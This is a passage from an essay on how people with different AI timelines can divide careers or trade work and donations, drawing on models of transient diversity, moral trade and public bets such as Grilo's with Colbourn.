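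The lecture slides *Network Models in Philosophy of Science* (2013) summarize Kitcher's conclusion similarly, saying that scientists who seek fame may produce more successful science than those who seek only the truth. In 2003, the philosopher Michael Strevens used similar reasoning to explain the priority rule, by which scientists give all the credit for a discovery to whoever makes it first. Because a second discovery of the same thing adds little for society, rewarding only the first encourages people to work where they are more likely to add something.

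Credit can therefore help spread researchers across theories, as disagreement does. Ines and Martin don't care about credit, but they don't need it if they can see how many people are working on each theory. Someone who wants only the group to succeed will join B as long as it has fewer than four people, because one more researcher helps the group most there.

Zollman's earlier work concerns how long a disagreement should last. His historical example is research into the cause of peptic ulcers. In the early twentieth century, some researchers blamed bacteria and others blamed stomach acid. Most gave up on the bacterial theory in the 1950s, after a large study found no sign of bacteria. The theory came back in the 1980s, when Barry Marshall and Robin Warren discovered the bacterium *Helicobacter pylori*. Researchers might have found it sooner if they had kept both lines of research going.

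*The Epistemic Benefit of Transient Diversity* (Zollman, 2009) models this kind of mistake. The basic set-up resembles a group of doctors choosing between an old treatment that works half the time and a new one whose success rate they don't know. In each round, every doctor uses the treatment they currently think is better, then updates on their own results and those of the colleagues they talk to. The new treatment is slightly better, but if it has a run of bad luck and everyone hears about it, they may all abandon it at once, and then nobody collects the results that would correct the mistake.

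Zollman found two ways to prevent this. The doctors can talk to fewer colleagues, so that misleading results spread more slowly, or start with beliefs so strong that a few such results don't change their minds. If the doctors have both few contacts and strong beliefs, they may never agree on the truth. He concluded that a community needs transient diversity. *Theory-choice, transient diversity and the efficiency of scientific inquiry* defines this as exploring rival theories side by side for long enough to identify the best one and converge on it.

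The benefit of talking less depends heavily on the model's settings. *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) reports at least 10,000 runs of the model for each of many settings. It compares groups in which everyone shares results with groups arranged in a ring, where each person talks to only two neighbours. Zollman had set the new treatment's success rate at 50.1%, which makes it very hard to tell apart from the old one. With ten people and a thousand trials each per round, the ring's advantage fell below two percentage points at a rate of 51% and vanished at 52.5%.

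Larger groups also gain less from the ring, and it slows them down more. With a hundred people and Zollman's original success rate, the fully connected group found the better treatment 99.12% of the time, after an average of 20 rounds. The ring always found it, but took 1,977 rounds. Rosenstock and colleagues conclude that limiting communication helps only when the problem is hard, meaning few researchers, little data per round and theories that perform almost equally well. They accept that some transient diversity is necessary in all the models they discuss. They also mention an experiment in which less connected groups of people seemed to do better at harder searches for high payoffs.

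*Maintaining Transient Diversity Is a General Principle for Improving Collective Problem Solving* argues that many other things help teams find good solutions by keeping rival ideas alive, including people's reluctance to change what they are doing and mistakes in passing on information. Rosenstock and colleagues suggest that it is better for some people to keep investigating the less promising theory, or for everyone to demand more data before settling, than for researchers to ignore good evidence. Keeping an independent impression for research has a similar effect, because Ines can share everything she knows and still pursue her own line.

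Forecasting AI looks like one of the hard problems, because there is little data and few people work on it full-time. But these models only weakly support sending people with different timelines to different causes. A doctor who uses the new treatment produces evidence about whether it works, whereas Martin's work on pandemics teaches him almost nothing about when AI will arrive. The models are a stronger argument for keeping several methods of forecasting AI in use, or several approaches to making it safe. Also, a process that reaches the truth slowly won't help Ines if AI arrives in five years.

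### Which divisions survive full agreement

If Ines and Martin agreed about everything, they might still do different jobs. The swap would still make sense given their skills, unless they both strongly favoured one cause. Differences in position would also remain, such as that between an AI company employee and a student.

Diminishing returns would also keep people in different kinds of work, even if they all had the same skills. In the earlier example of a hundred people, the best planned split still put 31 of them in pandemic work. If everyone agreed, nobody would have a special reason to be among the 31, so the group would need another way to choose them, such as asking who minds least.

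If two people came to share a forecast, they would no longer have a reason to divide work based only on their different timelines. If they are equally skilled and returns are close to linear, both should join whichever cause the shared forecast favours. They would also have no reason to exchange donations unless their values differed.

Before spending months arguing about timelines, Ines and Martin could therefore each write down what they would do if the other were right, and what they would do at the midpoint between their views. If the answers are all the same, the argument can't change their careers.

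## Making an exchange of work hold

Ines and Martin might compare forecasts, still disagree, and agree to swap work. Each would then have a reason to break the agreement, even though neither is selfish.

### Two doctors and one epidemic

*The Epistemic Prisoner's Dilemma* (MBlume, 2009) describes two doctors in a village with an epidemic. One is more than 99% sure the disease is malaria, and the other is just as sure it is bird flu. A third doctor, whom they both trust, knows the answer but won't reveal it yet. He puts them in separate rooms and offers each a choice between 5,000 units of the drug they believe in and 10,000 units of the drug they think is useless. The doctor who believes the disease is malaria judges the outcome only by the amount of malaria drug.

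| | Colleague takes 5,000 units of bird-flu drug | Colleague takes 10,000 units of malaria drug |
|---|---|---|
| Takes 5,000 units of malaria drug | 5,000 | 15,000 |
| Takes 10,000 units of bird-flu drug | 0 | 10,000 |

This doctor expects 5,000 more useful units from taking the malaria drug, whatever the colleague does. The colleague reasons the same way about bird flu, so the village gets 5,000 units of each drug but can use only one of the two drugs. If each doctor had taken the drug they thought was useless, the village would have had 10,000 useful units whichever disease it was.

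MBlume thought the doctors should cooperate, as in an ordinary prisoner's dilemma. They could do even better by sharing their evidence and agreeing on a probability. If the odds favoured one disease by more than two to one, they should take all 15,000 units of the drug for it.

Readers disagreed about what a doctor should do if that fails. One would persuade the colleague to cooperate and then break the agreement, because breaking it saves 5,000 or 15,000 people, while keeping it saves none or 10,000. When someone asked what would happen if the diagnosis was wrong, this reader replied that people can only act on the information they have. Another reader thought the doctors should cooperate regardless of how they came by their preferences, because cooperating was the only Pareto improvement available.

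A more useful reply was that a doctor should cooperate only if doing so makes the colleague at least 50 percentage points more likely to cooperate. The doctor gives up 5,000 units by cooperating and gains 10,000 if the colleague cooperates. Raising the chance of that gain by 50 percentage points is worth 5,000 units on average, which just offsets the loss. Two people in separate rooms who have never discussed the matter may not have that much influence on each other.

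Another reader doubted that a doctor who respected the colleague could stay 99% sure, and would give each diagnosis a 50% chance, which makes the 10,000 units an easy choice. A doctor choosing alone should take the smaller package only if they are more than two-thirds sure of their own diagnosis, so moderate deference is enough to remove the dilemma.

### The same dilemma for Ines and Martin

Each of them still produces 3 units a year in the field they trained in and 1 in the other. Suppose Ines weights a unit of AI safety work at 0.9 and a unit of pandemic work at 0.1, while Martin weights AI safety at 0.2 and pandemics at 0.8. If they keep to the swap, Ines stays in virology and Martin stays in machine learning to work on AI safety.

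| | Martin keeps to the swap | Martin leaves for pandemic work |
|---|---|---|
| Ines keeps to the swap | Ines 3.0, Martin 3.0 | Ines 0.4, Martin 3.2 |
| Ines leaves for AI safety | Ines 3.6, Martin 0.8 | Ines 1.0, Martin 1.0 |

Ines gains 0.6 by leaving whatever Martin does, and he gains 0.2. If both leave, each ends up with 1.0 instead of 3.0.

The swap is worth making only because both people would otherwise follow their beliefs into a field they are bad at, and those same beliefs give each of them a reason to break it. If Ines's weight on AI safety is w, she gains 4w − 3 by leaving, which is 0.6 at a weight of 0.9, 0.2 at 0.8 and nothing at 0.75. At any of these weights, the swap is worth 2.0 more to her than sorting by belief. A conversation that moves her from 0.9 to 0.8 therefore cuts what she would gain by leaving by two thirds without making the swap less valuable to her, which is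 a good reason to discuss timelines before making a deal.

The condition from the doctors' case is also easier to meet here. Ines loses 0.6 by keeping to the swap and gains 2.6 if Martin keeps to it. She should therefore keep to it if doing so makes him at least 23 percentage points more likely to do the same. Martin should keep to it if doing so makes Ines at least 9 points more likely to.

Diminishing returns can also weaken the temptation. One reader pointed out that the doctors have a true prisoner's dilemma only if the village has more than 10,000 patients. With fewer, a doctor whose colleague cooperates has no use for the extra 5,000 units. If Ines and Martin were the only people in their fields and output rose with the square root of effort, Ines would score 1.80 by leaving the swap while Martin kept to it, compared with 1.73 if both kept to it. Martin would score only 1.60 by leaving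 while she kept to it, so he would keep to the deal if he expected her to. But in fields with hundreds of people, two newcomers barely affect the returns, so the table above is more accurate.

Betrayal also has milder consequences in MBlume's story than it would in real life. The third doctor reveals the diagnosis straight afterwards, so each doctor expects the colleague to be grateful for the broken promise. Nobody will tell Martin next week when AI is going to arrive, so if Ines leaves, he will think she has cheated him.

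### Two things each has to trust

Ord divides the problem of trust in moral trade into two parts, and both apply to a work swap. The first is factual trust, or confidence that the other side is doing what it promised. Someone who buys fruit can inspect it before paying, but Victoria, who donates in return for Paul giving up meat, can't watch everything he eats. Ines can easily find out where Martin works, but it is much harder for her to know whether he is working on the problems she cares about or spending his best hours on a pandemic project in the evenings.

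The second is counterfactual trust, confidence that the other side would have acted differently without the deal. Martin gives up 0.2 to keep Ines in virology. If her weight on AI safety is really 0.7, she would have stayed anyway, and he could have moved to pandemic work and had 3.2 instead of 3.0. So she has a reason to sound more worried about AI than she is. Ord notes that even an honest person may not know what they would have done. Paul can be fairly sure that he wasn't about to become a vegetarian this year, but not that he never would have.

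Contracts help with the first problem but not the second. They are also a poor fit for careers. As Ord explains, the law doesn't force actors to make a film they signed up for, but makes them pay if they don't. He suggests that parties to a moral trade could have a third party hold money in escrow, which they would forfeit if they broke the deal.

To see how much money this might take, suppose that $100,000 pays for one unit of work in either field, and that Ines's deposit goes to pandemic work if she leaves and to AI safety otherwise. She loses 0.8 for each $100,000 she forfeits, so a deposit of $75,000 would cancel a year's temptation of 0.6. If she thinks she has only an even chance of being caught, perhaps because she plans to keep her job but neglect it, the deposit has to be $150,000. Martin would need about $33,000, or $67,000 with the same chance of being caught. Few researchers could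 put up such sums every year. Unlike a donor's promise of money, a promise to spend a career on something can't be made legally binding by a deed.

Ord adds that people who judge actions only by their results are especially hard to trust. Under most theories of this kind, they should break a deal if nobody can enforce it and breaking it wouldn't harm their reputation. Someone who thinks breaking a promise is wrong in itself makes a better partner. This is a problem for people who choose careers by calculating impact, since they will use the same calculation to decide when to leave the swap.

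### Remedies and their limits

If each party can check on the other and stop cooperating if the other does, they face a repeated dilemma instead of a single one. In the doctors' thread, the reader who planned to cheat would have cooperated over three rounds, because three rounds of cooperation yield 30,000 units, while cheating once and losing the colleague's trust yields 25,000. But if both know that the third round is the last, the best plan is to cheat in that round, which yields 35,000. The colleague can work this out too, and may then cheat in the second round. Ord therefore relies on the parties not knowing how many rounds are left.

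Neither Ines nor Martin knows when AI will arrive, so their swap has no known end date. Suppose that if Ines leaves the swap, Martin eventually notices and leaves too, and they then work apart until AI arrives. If she expects AI in five years on average, she does better by keeping to the swap as long as he would react within about seven years. If she expects it in a year and a half on average, he would have to react within about two years. The swap can therefore survive short timelines, but someone who thinks AI is only months away has little future cooperation to lose.

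Ord thinks that counterfactual trust is easiest over a short period, such as a year, and between friends who believe each other's account of what they would otherwise have done. Ines and Martin could each promise to stay in their present field for one more year and then decide again. This is easier because neither has to change fields. If she had already gone into AI safety and he into biology, one of them would have to resign first, and a year would be too short for either to retrain.

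Repeated one-year promises may eventually become unnecessary. The longer Ines stays in virology, the better she gets at it relative to AI safety. With a weight of 0.9, she stops wanting to leave once she is nine times as productive in virology as in AI safety, and Martin stops wanting to leave once he is four times as productive in machine learning. From then on each would stay without a deal, so neither would be giving the other anything extra.

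**Public commitments.** One suggestion in the doctors' thread was that a doctor who could provably bind themselves should do so. If only one of them could, that doctor should promise to take the 10,000 units, offer to trade them for the colleague's 10,000, and destroy them if the colleague refused. People can't provably bind themselves, but they can announce a promise and risk their reputation on it. This is a weak constraint on Ines because her reputation depends on whom she works with. If she leaves virology for AI safety, her new colleagues will probably congratulate her for following the evidence.

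**A funder who pays for both roles.** Ord counts a charity's donor and its employee as parties to a moral trade, since the donor pays for good work that the employee wouldn't otherwise do. If one funder pays both Ines and Martin, they don't need to trust each other, because each has an ordinary job and the funder can make each grant depend on the other person staying. But Ines can still resign if an AI safety organisation offers her a salary, and a funder who puts a weight above 0.75 on AI safety would rather have both of them working on it.

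The payment can also come from one of the partners. Ord suggests evening out a deal by moving donations to a charity the other side prefers. This could make the earlier failed swap work, in which Ines valued AI safety work at twelve times pandemic work, Martin valued it at a little under half, and she wouldn't return to virology. By her valuation, staying in virology loses 9 units, counted in pandemic work. If Martin moves donations worth 0.82 units a year from pandemics to AI safety, she breaks even. By his valuation, moving the donations loses about 0.4 units and having her in virology gains about 2.5. He can also stop the donations in the month she leaves.

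Paying people to stay risks encouraging them to threaten to leave. Ord's example is someone who takes up eating meat in the hope that others will pay him to stop.

**Community norms.** Most of the trust in ordinary trade comes from custom. Ord points out that if a greengrocer kept a dollar of your change, you would have trouble getting the police to recover it, yet this rarely happens. A community where people expect to hear about broken agreements could protect work swaps in a similar way. Todd said in his 2017 talk that being around people who want to help others changes the social norms. But norms protect a swap only if members recognise it as a promise, and in a community whose main advice is to do whatever has the most impact, breaking a promise can look like good judgement.

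### When one party's timelines change

A swap could last for years, and both people will see new evidence in that time. Suppose Ines comes to expect AI to arrive later, and her weight on AI safety falls from 0.9 to 0.6. She would now stay in virology even without the swap. If Martin finds out, he can leave for pandemic work knowing that she will stay, which raises his score from 3.0 to 3.2 and lowers hers from 3.0 to 1.6. This gives her a reason to hide what she has learned, which would be bad for them both because each treats the other's forecast as evidence.

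If her timelines get shorter, she is more tempted to quit the deal while the other person keeps to it, but she still has no reason to want it to end for both of them. A swap produces 3 units of each kind of work and sorting produces only 1 of each, so she prefers the swap whatever weight she gives each kind.

The best reason to end the exchange is that both people change their minds in the same direction. If new evidence brings Martin to a weight of 0.9 as well, both would score 3.6 if Ines worked in AI safety and 3.0 if she stayed in virology, so he should release her. The prospect of release also gives her a reason to keep trying to persuade him. Pelc's *Who's Afraid of Moral Trade?* treats this as typical of moral trade. People who exchange fruit benefit from having different tastes, but a party to a moral trade would rather the other side came to share their view.

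People who swap work can write most of the safeguards into their agreement at the start. Each could promise to report any large change in their forecast, to give a year's notice before leaving, and to release the other if both think the swap no longer makes sense. Promising to stay through the notice period even after a change of mind makes honest reporting less risky.

It helps to settle such terms early. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* observes that some deals are possible only while both sides are uncertain. A homeowner and an insurer can both gain from a policy before lightning strikes, but not afterwards. In a work swap, unlike insurance, both sides deliver at the same time. If Ines and Martin stop after three years, each has had three years of the other's work and neither owes the other anything.

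### Does choosing by impact amount to free-riding?

Sbehmer (2020) argued in *Effective altruism and free riding* that people trying to do good face prisoner's dilemmas nearly all the time. In the main example, two donors have $1,000 each. One thinks AI safety is 50% more valuable than work on climate change, the other thinks the same of conservation, and neither cares much about the other's favourite. If each funds their favourite, each gets the equivalent of $1,500 spent on climate work. If both fund climate work, each gets $2,000, a third more. With a third donor who has a different favourite, each would still get $1,500 if all three funded their favourites, but $3,000 if all three funded climate work.

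According to Sbehmer, the standard method for comparing causes leads to the worse outcome. People estimate what an extra dollar or year of work would achieve by their own values, and rate a cause lower if others already fund it. They then free-ride by leaving climate change to everyone else and putting their own money into causes that few others value. Sbehmer notes that people with identical values have the same problem while they disagree about facts. For Ines and Martin, the equivalent of climate work would be something useful whenever AI arrives, such as resilience, which both might neglect because it is neither's first choice.

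Sbehmer was less sure that free-riding is a mistake. If everybody else free-rides and cooperation is hard to build, free-riding may be the best anyone can do. Sbehmer worried that teaching the method widely could damage existing cooperation, and thought effective altruists mostly cooperated with each other and free-rode on outsiders.

Commenters questioned how often the dilemma arises. One noted that it disappears if each donor thinks their favourite is ten times as good as the shared cause. With constant returns, compromise helps two donors only if each one's favourite is less than twice as good as the shared cause, and four donors only if it is less than four times as good. Sbehmer answered that under diminishing returns some improvement nearly always exists, but accepted that it might be small. Another commenter asked who would return the favour, since "the climate movement" can't notice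 that someone has cooperated and decide to help them. A third thought that a cooperative world would fund much the same things anyway, since at about $5 million per life, Americans alone should be willing to pay roughly $1.5 trillion to reduce the risk of extinction by a tenth of a percentage point.

The tenfold objection is strong against compromise causes, and people with very different timelines may well disagree by that much. It doesn't apply to a work swap between people with crossed skills. The swap produces more of both people's favourites than sorting does, so it is better than sorting however far apart their valuations are.

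Sbehmer's argument does apply to the decision that comes after the agreement. If Ines asks every year where she thinks she would add the most, the answer will always be AI safety. To keep the swap going, she has to compare the outcome if both keep to it with the outcome if both leave.

### Would people accept such a trade?

Most evidence about how well such exchanges hold comes from politics. In the US presidential elections of 2000 and 2004, websites matched supporters of Ralph Nader in swing states with supporters of the Democratic candidate in safe states, so that each could vote for the other's choice where it would count more. Ord reports that thousands of people used these sites. Because ballots are secret, they couldn't check on each other, and nobody knows how many kept their promise.

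Pelc tested people's willingness directly in two survey experiments with American respondents in 2024. In the first, Pelc asked 2,244 people to imagine that they had $100 for a political cause and had met someone with $100 for the opposing one. They were then asked whether they would agree that both should instead give to a charity they liked, such as a children's hospital. When the causes were the two main parties, 86% agreed, compared with 73% when they were the two sides of the abortion debate.

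Pelc then made the offer less attractive. The second experiment ran in the last days of the presidential campaign, included only Democrats and Republicans, and replaced the charity with public parks. Of 2,139 people, 83% still agreed. Among strong partisans 78% agreed, compared with 88% of moderates, but whether the other person was a strong partisan or a moderate made almost no difference.

People in the first experiment also gave their main reason to hesitate. Distrust was the most common specific answer, chosen by 27% of those offered the deal about parties and 23% of those offered the one about abortion. Only 14% and 17%, respectively, objected to making deals over political or moral beliefs at all. Some people first read about members of Congress trading votes, which was meant to make the idea seem normal, but it made them less willing to agree.

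These figures are encouraging about attitudes but give little evidence of how people would behave, because no money changed hands, so nobody had a chance to cheat, and a career is a much larger commitment than $100. Repledge, a website meant to arrange such trades with real party donations, never carried one out in 2012. Ord attributes this to unresolved legal questions, while Pelc reports that the regulator eventually approved the site but that it lacked the money to start.

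It would help if trading itself built trust. In Pelc's draft, people who had been told the other side agreed were slightly more tolerant of that side, though the effect wasn't statistically significant. But the abstract of a later version, *Moral Trade Under Polarization*, suggests that trading may reduce polarisation by fostering tolerance.

### Deals that apply only if AI moves fast

In a comment under Linch's post, Ozzie Gooen proposed a way for effective altruists to deal with people outside their community. Effective altruists expect AI to move faster and be more dangerous than most other lobbyists do, so Gooen suggested that effective altruists focus their lobbying on the specific situations they worry about and give up more of the "normal worlds" to the other side.

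For example, a safety group might think there is a 60% chance of very rapid AI progress, while an industry group puts it at 5%. They consider a trade in which the industry group accepts a strict law that takes effect only if an AI system passes a specified test, and the safety group stops campaigning for milder rules. If progress is very rapid, the law would be worth 100 to the safety group and −100 to the industry group. If progress is slower, the milder rules would have been worth 20 to the safety group and −20 to the industry group. The safety group therefore expects to gain 60 and lose 8 from the trade, and the industry group expects to lose 5 and gain 19. Both should accept, without having to agree about AI.

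Such a deal needs less continuing trust than a work swap, because the state enforces the law once it is enacted. But the industry group would have a strong reason to seek a repeal as soon as AI came close to passing the test, and AI companies would probably be richer and more influential by then. The two groups could also disagree about whether a system had passed. And neither group can bind anyone else, so another safety group could still campaign for the milder rules.

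Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, recommend something similar as policy. Governments would avoid overregulating AI in the short term while building their capacity to act. Winter and Bullock think this could reduce risk without meaningfully slowing innovation. If they are right, industry would have little reason to oppose the policy, and the safety group wouldn't need to offer anything in exchange.

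## Exchanging donations now for donations later

Exchanging donations is much less demanding than swapping careers, which requires two people to work against their own beliefs for years. A dollar does as much for AI safety whether or not the donor believes in the cause. In the forum proposal about Alice and Bob, Bob funds AI safety until 2030, and Alice then repays him by donating a larger amount to global health, unless an existential catastrophe has happened first.

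### Why timing creates a gain

Alice wants the money early because she thinks a catastrophe will probably come before she has to repay it. She also thinks AI safety needs money before powerful AI arrives, so a dollar now is worth more to her cause than a dollar in five years, even if AI turns out well. Bob can wait, as long as global health charities will use the money about as well later and he gets enough extra to make up for the delay.

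Suppose Bob gives $10,000 now and Alice promises $15,000 in five years, both in today's prices. If Bob instead invested the money at 5% a year above inflation, he would have about $12,800 by then. He sees a 5% chance of a catastrophe before then, so he expects $14,250 from Alice on average, assuming she keeps her word. Alice puts the chance at 70%, so she expects to pay $4,500 on average for $10,000 that her cause can use immediately.

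Bob should accept any promise above about $13,400. If Alice values a dollar in a surviving world as much as a dollar for AI safety today, she should be willing to promise up to about $33,000. Any amount in between seems to benefit both of them, though whether two people can really both gain from holding different beliefs is a separate question.

### The Caplan–Yudkowsky bet

An ordinary bet on the end of the world doesn't work, because the person who predicted it can't collect. The economist Bryan Caplan got around this by paying first in a bet with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and researcher who expects advanced AI to kill everyone. In January 2017, Caplan announced that he had sent Yudkowsky $100 (Caplan 2017). In return, Yudkowsky owes him $200, adjusted for inflation, unless AI that humans don't control ends the world by 1 January 2030.

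Doubling money in 13 years takes a return of about 5.5% a year above inflation. Caplan explained in *My End-of-the-World Bet with Eliezer Yudkowsky* that he saw the deal mainly as a bet that real interest rates would stay below that. The price is therefore weak evidence of how likely either of them thought doom was, since someone with no fear of AI might borrow at the same rate. Yudkowsky also had a more playful motive, asking Caplan to announce that Yudkowsky was trying to use Caplan's perfect betting record to keep the world in existence.

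The bet is a precedent for paying the pessimist first, but it isn't an exchange of donations because neither man has to give the money to charity.

### The Grilo–Colbourn deal

Vasco Grilo, the sceptic of short timelines, modelled a larger deal with Greg Colbourn on Caplan's bet. Colbourn is a donor who supports PauseAI, which campaigns to halt development of the most powerful AI. He thought AGI was zero to five years away and had about a 90% chance of causing doom if it came. Grilo put the risk of human extinction at about one in ten million a year.

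Grilo (2024) published the terms in *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 k€ that AI will not kill us*. He gave €10,000 to PauseAI immediately. If Colbourn or any of his heirs is alive at the end of 2027, Colbourn has to transfer €20,000 in January 2028, adjusted for US inflation since April 2024. Grilo will decide in December 2027 whether the money goes to him or to an organisation. He prefers an organisation, because he would lose 10% to tax if he received the money himself. If he can't decide, for example because he has died, it goes to the last organisation he named. When he wrote the post, this was The Humane League, which campaigns for farmed animals.

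Grilo put the length of the deal at 3.67 years. Doubling the money over that period means a return of about 21% a year above inflation. Grilo otherwise keeps his savings in a global share fund, and he assumed it would return 5% a year above inflation, which would turn €10,000 into about €12,000. He therefore needs to receive 60% of the promised €20,000, on average, to break even, and he expected to receive 90%.

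From this he calculated that the deal would add about €8,000 to his donations, the expected €18,000 minus the €10,000 he paid. That seems too high, because his own break-even calculation assumes the money would otherwise have grown in the fund. Subtracting the €12,000 it would have reached by 2028 gives a gain of about €6,000.

Grilo's side of the deal rests on different cause priorities as well as different beliefs about AI. He had given 78% of his past donations to a fund that mainly supports AI safety, but had since become sceptical about the value of reducing existential risk at all and thought the best opportunities were in animal welfare. He estimated that campaigns for better treatment of chickens were about 1,440 times as cost-effective as GiveWell's top charities, a figure that depends heavily on how much a chicken's suffering counts. Someone who agreed with him about extinction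 but cared most about pandemics could have made the same deal and named a different charity.

The deal is also about whether AI causes doom rather than when it arrives. Someone who expects AGI in 2027 but thinks it will probably go well could take Grilo's side of the deal, and one commenter who was worried about AI offered to do so.

### Would a loan be cheaper?

Zach Stein-Perlman, commenting under Grilo's post, thought Colbourn had made a bad bet because he could have borrowed €10,000, given it to PauseAI and repaid about €15,000 four years later. Over the 3.67 years, a €10,000 loan grows to about €14,200 at 10% annual interest, or about €16,700 at 15%. Colbourn instead owes €20,000 plus inflation, which comes to about €22,300 if prices rise by 3% a year.

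Colbourn's fear of AI gives him a reason to borrow, but not to pay Grilo more than a bank would charge, because a catastrophe that killed everyone would cancel either loan. Likewise, Alice might be willing to promise Bob $33,000, but if a bank would lend to her at 10% above inflation, she would owe it only about $16,100 after five years.

Colbourn answered that he couldn't get a bank loan because he had no stable income. He could borrow against his cryptocurrency at about 10%, but the rate might rise above 15%, and he might lose the collateral. Stein-Perlman suggested borrowing against his investments instead. Colbourn replied that if they fell by half, the lender could force him to sell. Even with these obstacles, he could probably have got better terms than 21%, since he was the only borrower and several other people offered to take Grilo's side, one of them for a six-figure sum.

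One advantage of a donation exchange over a loan is that the repayment goes to a good cause. Another commenter pointed out that Colbourn might prefer a large gift to an animal charity over paying interest. At 10% interest and 3% inflation, he should prefer the deal if he values a euro for The Humane League at more than about 36% of a euro for himself. Colbourn said he very much approved of Grilo's concern for animals but would have gone ahead whatever Grilo did with the winnings.

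A reader of the Alice and Bob proposal also asked why Alice didn't take out a loan. The author replied that Alice might still see a 20% chance that AI won't arrive quickly or won't change much. If she couldn't risk being unable to repay a bank in that case, she couldn't donate the whole loan. Owing donations to Bob might feel safer, since he could give her more time. But the author conceded that Bob might then be taking a large risk, and that a contract strict enough to protect him would put Alice in much the same position as a bank loan.

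### Setting the repayment aside

Grilo would be safest if Colbourn put the €20,000 where he couldn't touch it. But then Colbourn would be tying up €20,000 to get €10,000 to PauseAI, when he could give PauseAI the €20,000 directly. One commenter made this objection and credited the underlying point to Yudkowsky. Another said that a bet on doom can't benefit someone who expects doom unless they plan to spend all their money before the repayment date.

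Colbourn replied that he planned to keep about half his money for the longer term, because he thought there was about a 50% chance of surviving the next five years. He also hoped that his investments, which included start-ups and cryptocurrency, would more than double if the world survived.

Suppose his investments exactly doubled after inflation by January 2028. Selling €10,000 of them to fund PauseAI would then cost him €20,000 if the world survives, the same as the deal. So if he can sell them, borrowing from Grilo leaves him better off than selling only if they grow faster than 21% a year. That would be an exceptional return, and even then a lender who charged 15% would be cheaper than Grilo.

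Future earnings and property are better sources of repayment, because Alice can't donate next year's salary today and may not want to sell a house in a hurry. Colbourn was willing to make deals for up to $250,000 and said that, at worst, he could sell a house he rented out. A lender could also in principle claim property, so it offers some security without locking up cash that PauseAI could use.

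### Repayment by someone who expects doom

A borrower who is nearly certain of doom has a reason not to save for the repayment. One commenter argued that such a person should spend the extra money on preventing the catastrophe and deal with a damaged reputation in the unlikely event that everyone survives. The commenter added that nobody could rationally make such a bet with *them* in good faith.

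Colbourn said he thought the world was maybe 60% doomed. He said he wouldn't cheat even if it were more than 90%, because he saw people exploiting shared resources for short-term gain as a large part of why AI was so dangerous. He also said he valued his public reputation more than the sums at stake. Ord recommends this kind of partner, who has a reason to keep a promise besides the results of keeping it.

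Grilo had considered the risk that Colbourn would spend the money on AI safety instead of paying. He expected the world to look about as risky at the end of 2027 as it had in 2024, so he thought Colbourn would be no more worried and would pay. That assumption looks weaker now that several prominent forecasters have shortened their timelines. If Colbourn is alive in January 2028, he will owe €20,000 to an animal charity, but he may still think that AI is about to kill everyone and that PauseAI needs the money more than ever.

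Any exchange with a fixed date can end without convincing the person with short timelines that she was wrong. If Alice's median forecast for AI is 2030, reaching 2031 safely won't convince her. She may just move her forecast back by a year or two.

### Is the deal mainly a signal?

Colbourn said he bet mainly to back his stated views with money. He hoped the public attention would persuade even one more person to take the danger as seriously as he did, so he would rather have bet against an "effective accelerationist", someone who wants AI to advance as fast as possible, than against another altruist. He thought a smaller bet would have had less impact, because Caplan and Yudkowsky had already made one.

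If the world survives, the deal costs Colbourn about €8,000 more than the 10% loan would have. He thought there was about a 50% chance he would never have to repay, so by his estimate the publicity cost him about €4,000 on average. That could be a reasonable price for a post that drew so many comments, but it is unknown whether the post changed anyone's mind.

One commenter thought it slightly bad for people to make bets that lose money on average, present them as a test of belief, and hope to make up the loss through publicity, because this makes it harder for others to tell what the bettors believe. The commenter credited Colbourn with being unusually open about it. Colbourn denied that he expected to lose money, citing his investments and the chance that he would never have to repay. The deal's value as a public signal complicates its use as evidence about donation exchanges, since a short-timeline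 donor who wanted only to fund AI safety might have refused Grilo's terms.

### The conditional gift of 2025

Colbourn made a second deal in March 2025 with a forum user called bruce, who gave $5,000 to PauseAI US. Colbourn promised to pay bruce, or a charity bruce chooses, $3,125 in July 2026 and $4,375 in January 2028, both adjusted for inflation. He owes each payment only if more than a billion biological humans are alive at the time. Neither party seems to have reported publicly whether Colbourn paid the first instalment.

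bruce (2025), in *Legal template for conditional gift deed as an alternative to wagers on AI doom*, described the odds as less favourable than Grilo's. The two repayments total one and a half times the original gift, while Grilo's is twice his. But bruce should get some of the money after only 16 months, so the yearly return is also about 21% above inflation. With the same 5% investment return that Grilo assumed, bruce would need about 74% of the promised money to break even, compared with Grilo's 60%.

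The main innovation was to arrange the deal as a conditional gift, because a court may refuse to enforce a bet. bruce shared a template for a deed, a formal document that can make a promised gift binding, and hoped it would encourage others to make similar deals. According to the post, the template didn't guarantee enforcement. Nick Laing, a commenter, said he would do the same with half the money and accept a threshold of five billion people. He didn't really see it as a wager and thought "donation trade" was a better description.

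The instalments also give the lender early warning of a default. If Colbourn missed the July 2026 payment, bruce would know 18 months ahead that the larger one might not arrive. Grilo has to wait until January 2028 to find out whether the loan will be repaid.

Colbourn later took Caplan's bet too. In *Another End-of-the-World Bet* (2026), Caplan reported paying him $250 in return for $500, adjusted for inflation, if the world hasn't ended by 1 January 2030. The term is less than four years, so the return is at least 19% a year after inflation. Caplan argued that people who expect AI to end the world should be borrowing heavily, and said he had never met one who claimed to be doing so to enjoy their final years.

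Colbourn was the borrower in all three recent deals, and the final payments aren't due until 2028 and 2030. The deals show that someone will accept such terms, but they provide little evidence of how many others would or how often borrowers would repay.

### Paying for attention or work

Daniel Kokotajlo had looked for a different kind of exchange in 2020. Posting as kokotajlod (2020), in *Is this a good way to bet on short timelines?*, he suggested three offers he might make to someone with longer timelines:

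1. He would pay the person now. If they later moved significantly towards his view, they would publicly admit he had been right and give him a platform.
2. He would pay for a recorded two-hour conversation about timelines, with the right to a second one later.
3. The person would spend a share of their working hours on projects of his choosing for five years. He would then spend the same share of his own hours on theirs for the rest of his life.

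The second offer came closest to working. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher with longer timelines, priced his time at $1,000 an hour, or at most $4,000 for both conversations. Kokotajlo said he might pay that, especially if he could count it towards his donations for the year. But Shah didn't expect either of them to change their mind much and said he would probably talk for free in a month or two. Neel Nanda, another sceptic of short timelines, offered to talk for free right away.

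The first offer had a similar weakness. Shah would have taken the money, but he said he would probably admit that Kokotajlo had been right even without it. Another problem, according to Kokotajlo, was that whoever took the money would decide whether he had been right and would have a reason to decide that he hadn't.

In the third offer, Martin and Ines trade hours instead of donations. Suppose Martin gives Ines a tenth of his time for five years, and she then gives him a tenth of hers. Under the exponential timelines used earlier, and counting only work done before AI arrives, Ines expects to receive about 3.2 years of this part-time help and to repay 1.8. Martin expects to give 4.6 years and would expect about 25 back if Ines never retired.

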